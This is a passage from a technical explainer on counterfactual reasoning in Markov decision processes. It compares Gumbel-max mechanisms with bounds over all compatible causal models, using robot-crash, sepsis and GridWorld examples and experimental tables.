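Tsirtsis, De and Rodriguez use Gumbel-max in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) because it gives a single answer and makes the noise efficient to sample.

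The arguments against stability are more persuasive when the exact number matters. Oberst and Sontag themselves say that data cannot test the assumption, and it can be false. Suppose fast attempts crash only on slick patches, and slow attempts crash only on thick carpet, where the robot gets stuck and tips over. This mechanism reproduces the MDP's crash probabilities if one attempt in ten meets a slick patch and one in fifty meets thick carpet. A robot that crashed at the fast speed must have been on a slick patch, so a slow attempt would certainly not have crashed. Stability excludes this mechanism because it requires that any attempt that crashes at the slow speed would also have crashed at the fast speed.

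Stability can also allow what it seems designed to exclude. Haugh and Singal consider a treatment with three possible outcomes:

| | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| With treatment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A doctor may know that the treatment never harms anyone, but stability still allows a patient whose outcome was "better" without treatment to have the outcome "bad" with it. This is because treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves that of "bad" unchanged. *Pathwise monotonicity* would exclude this case, since it requires that a better treatment never lead to a worse outcome for the same patient.

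Assuming stability may not be enough to determine the answer. For the robot, stability fixes the probability of an immediate slow crash at 0.2 but does not determine whether the other attempts would have reached the goal or stayed in s0, so success can still have any probability from 0.769 to 0.8. Oberst and Sontag left open whether Gumbel-max is the only general mechanism that satisfies stability. Haugh and Singal showed that it is not, and they recommend computing bounds over all stable mechanisms if stability is appropriate. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) adds stability and pathwise monotonicity to such a computation as linear constraints, which often make the bounds much tighter.

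Lorberbom and colleagues point out that Gumbel-max does not keep the outcome unchanged as often as possible. For the robot, the two speeds lead to the same next state with probability about 0.503 under Gumbel-max, while another coupling reaches 0.52. They prove that no single mechanism maximizes this probability for every pair of distributions, and propose training a mechanism for a chosen purpose, such as estimating treatment effects with little variance. Choosing a mechanism this way makes sense for estimating averages, which are the same under every compatible mechanism, but low variance is no reason to believe its answer to a question about one accident.

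Some uses of counterfactuals do not need an exact answer. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 sepsis patients and trained a treatment policy on a model that left out glucose and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated this policy above the original one, although it was worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic, but it also identified individual patients for experts to review. About 10 per cent of all the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A reviewer with access to the patient's chart could spot this error even if the Gumbel-max mechanism was wrong.

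### When the observed run stops mattering

On longer runs, a counterfactual can lose its connection to the observation. Gumbel-max gives each possible next state its own noise, so an observed step provides information only about the noise of the states that were reachable in that step. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that if the alternative run is in a state where none of those states is reachable in the next step, its counterfactual probabilities for that step equal the ordinary ones. An analyst may then believe the result is specific to the accident when much of it describes an average new run.

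They therefore restrict the search for better policies. An observed step has *influence* on an alternative state and action if the two share at least one possible next state. With k-step influence, the alternative run must be able to return within k steps to a state and action that an observed step influences, so a small k keeps it near the observed run. When fewer than k steps of the observed run remain, they assume that the condition holds.

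In one experiment, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid entered a dangerous state on its third step. No policy with k up to 6 improved on this run, because all the permitted paths led back to the dangerous state. With k = 7 or more, the best policy reached the goal and achieved the maximum value. Improving on the run of a sepsis patient who died also required a large k. For a patient who was alive but not yet discharged at the end of the run, k = 3 was enough to achieve the optimal value.

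The restriction limits the analysis to cases where the observation affects the counterfactual probabilities Gumbel-max gives, but it does not show that those probabilities are correct. The return to ordinary probabilities in other cases is also a consequence of the mechanism. If the observed outcome had probability 0.1, an outcome with ordinary probability 0.5 elsewhere in the model can have any counterfactual probability from 0 to 1, depending on the SCM.

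### Bounds over all compatible models

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* bounds counterfactual probabilities without choosing a mechanism. It builds on a method by Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim in which each noise value stands for a complete list of outcomes, one for every state and action. An SCM is then a probability distribution over these lists. The bounds on a counterfactual probability are its minimum and maximum over all distributions that reproduce the MDP, and linear programming can find both.

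Solving this program directly is infeasible for most models, because 10 states and 4 actions already give 10⁴⁰ lists. But the bounds for a state-action pair depend only on the transition probabilities of that pair and of the observed step. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti prove that the program reduces to short formulas. Without further assumptions, these are the formulas given above for p and q.

Such bounds can be too wide to be useful, particularly over many steps. The paper therefore adds stability and a new assumption, *counterfactual monotonicity*, which has two parts:

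- Observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual world than in a new run.
- If an outcome was possible but did not occur, this cannot make it more likely in the counterfactual world than in a new run.

A three-state example motivates the second part. The system moved from state 0 to state 1 when it could also have moved to state 0 or 2, each with probability 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. The observation seems irrelevant to which of these two moves is more likely, yet Gumbel-max changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Counterfactual monotonicity keeps them at 0.4 and 0.6. Without that assumption, either probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

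For the crashed robot, the new bounds on a slow first attempt are

- crash: 0.02 to 0.2,
- goal: 0 to 0.5,
- s0: 0.3 to 0.98.

The probability of eventual success then lies between 0.769 and 0.9615. The upper limit has fallen from 1 to the interventional value because observing the fast crash can no longer raise the probability that a slow robot would have succeeded. Full stability would fix the probability of a slow crash at 0.2, but the method still gives a range because it applies stability only from the observed outcome to its alternatives. It does not use the fact that a slow crash would have implied a fast one.

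Counterfactual monotonicity can be false too. The robot that crashes on slick patches when it moves fast and on carpet when it moves slowly violates the first part of the assumption. An analyst who thinks such a mechanism is possible can drop the assumption and use the wider bounds.

The bounds for all transitions along the observed run form an *interval counterfactual MDP*. Robust value iteration then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward, just as for any other interval MDP.

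The experiments compare this robust policy with the policy that is best under Gumbel-max. The rewards below are worst-case values over all causal models within the bounds, averaged over 100 observed runs. Each width is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on a counterfactual probability. In GridWorld, a lower p makes moves less predictable.

| Environment | Reward, robust policy | Reward, Gumbel-max policy | Width with both assumptions | Width with neither | Time to build, robust | Time to build, Gumbel-max |
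|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 346 | 304 | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.26 s | 56 s |
| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | −81 | −230 | 0.552 | 0.646 | 0.34 s | 55 s |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 2.6 | 0.307 | 0.359 | 0.40 s | 100 s |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 | 0.138 | 0.140 | 688 s | 2,940 s |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 7.0 s | 74 s |

The robust policy maximises the same reward that this comparison measures, so no other policy could have beaten it. The size of the gap is more informative, since it shows how much a wrong choice of mechanism can reduce the reward. The robust method is also 4 to 251 times faster, because it evaluates formulas instead of sampling noise.

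The robust policy tends to stay close to the observed run, where the bounds are narrowest, and departs from it only for a guaranteed gain. In the less predictable GridWorld, after a run that narrowly avoided disaster, its lowest total reward over the sampled models was 14, compared with −598 for the Gumbel-max policy. But after a sepsis run that ended in death, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

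### When the probabilities are estimates as well

These bounds assume exact transition probabilities. Lally and colleagues have since extended them to interval MDPs learned from data, where the bounds cover every SCM compatible with any MDP within the intervals.

Suppose engineers saw 100 crashes in 1,000 fast attempts and 20 in 1,000 slow ones. The 95 per cent intervals for the crash probabilities are about 0.082 to 0.120 and 0.012 to 0.031. The upper bound on the probability that a slow attempt would also have crashed is now

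0.031 / 0.082 ≈ 0.38,

almost twice the 0.2 for exact probabilities. The lower bound falls from 0.02 to 0.012. Uncertainty about the *fast* crash probability matters here because the calculation divides by it, whereas it has no effect on an ordinary check of the always-slow policy.

If the learned intervals contain the true MDP with probability at least 90 per cent, the counterfactual intervals contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least that probability. This guarantee depends on stability and counterfactual monotonicity, which no amount of data can confirm. The analyst must also know which transitions are possible, and the method sets a minimum probability for each of them, usually 0.01.

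The upper bounds and most of the lower bounds are tight, meaning that some compatible model attains each one. For the other lower bounds, Lally and colleagues use a simpler formula that may give too low a value, which is safe but pessimistic. An exact optimisation changed at most 4.4 per cent of the transitions in their experiments.

They tested the bounds on GridWorld with p = 0.9 by averaging them over 100 runs of a poor policy. The averages should enclose the true value of the better policy, which is 333:

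| Model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| Learned from 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| Learned from 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data shrink the difference towards 138 but not below it. The remainder comes from the unknown causal mechanism.

The method can also find the fewest changes to the observed actions that guarantee a desired expected reward. It adds a counter of the changes still available to the state, then runs robust value iteration for zero changes, one change, and so on, until the guaranteed reward is high enough. In one GridWorld run that ended in a fire, a single change let most alternative runs avoid the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60 per cent reached it. The number of actions to blame for the accident thus depends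 on whether the alternative has only to avoid the fire or also to reach the goal.

Policies computed from 100,000 runs did almost as well in the worst case as those computed from exact probabilities. On Frozen Lake, for example, the values were 34.6 and 34.7, while a Gumbel-max policy that also allowed for estimation error achieved only −4.8. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many actions had to change. An investigator who relied on it might blame one decision even though changing that decision alone would not have guaranteed a better outcome.

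The intervals can also combine probabilities from different causal models, so the worst case may not correspond to any single model. The guarantee still holds, but the method may require more changes than necessary. Few investigators will have 100,000 recorded runs, and the intervals are wider with less data. Lally and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future work, so oil that stays on the floor after the first attempt could still make the bounds wrong.
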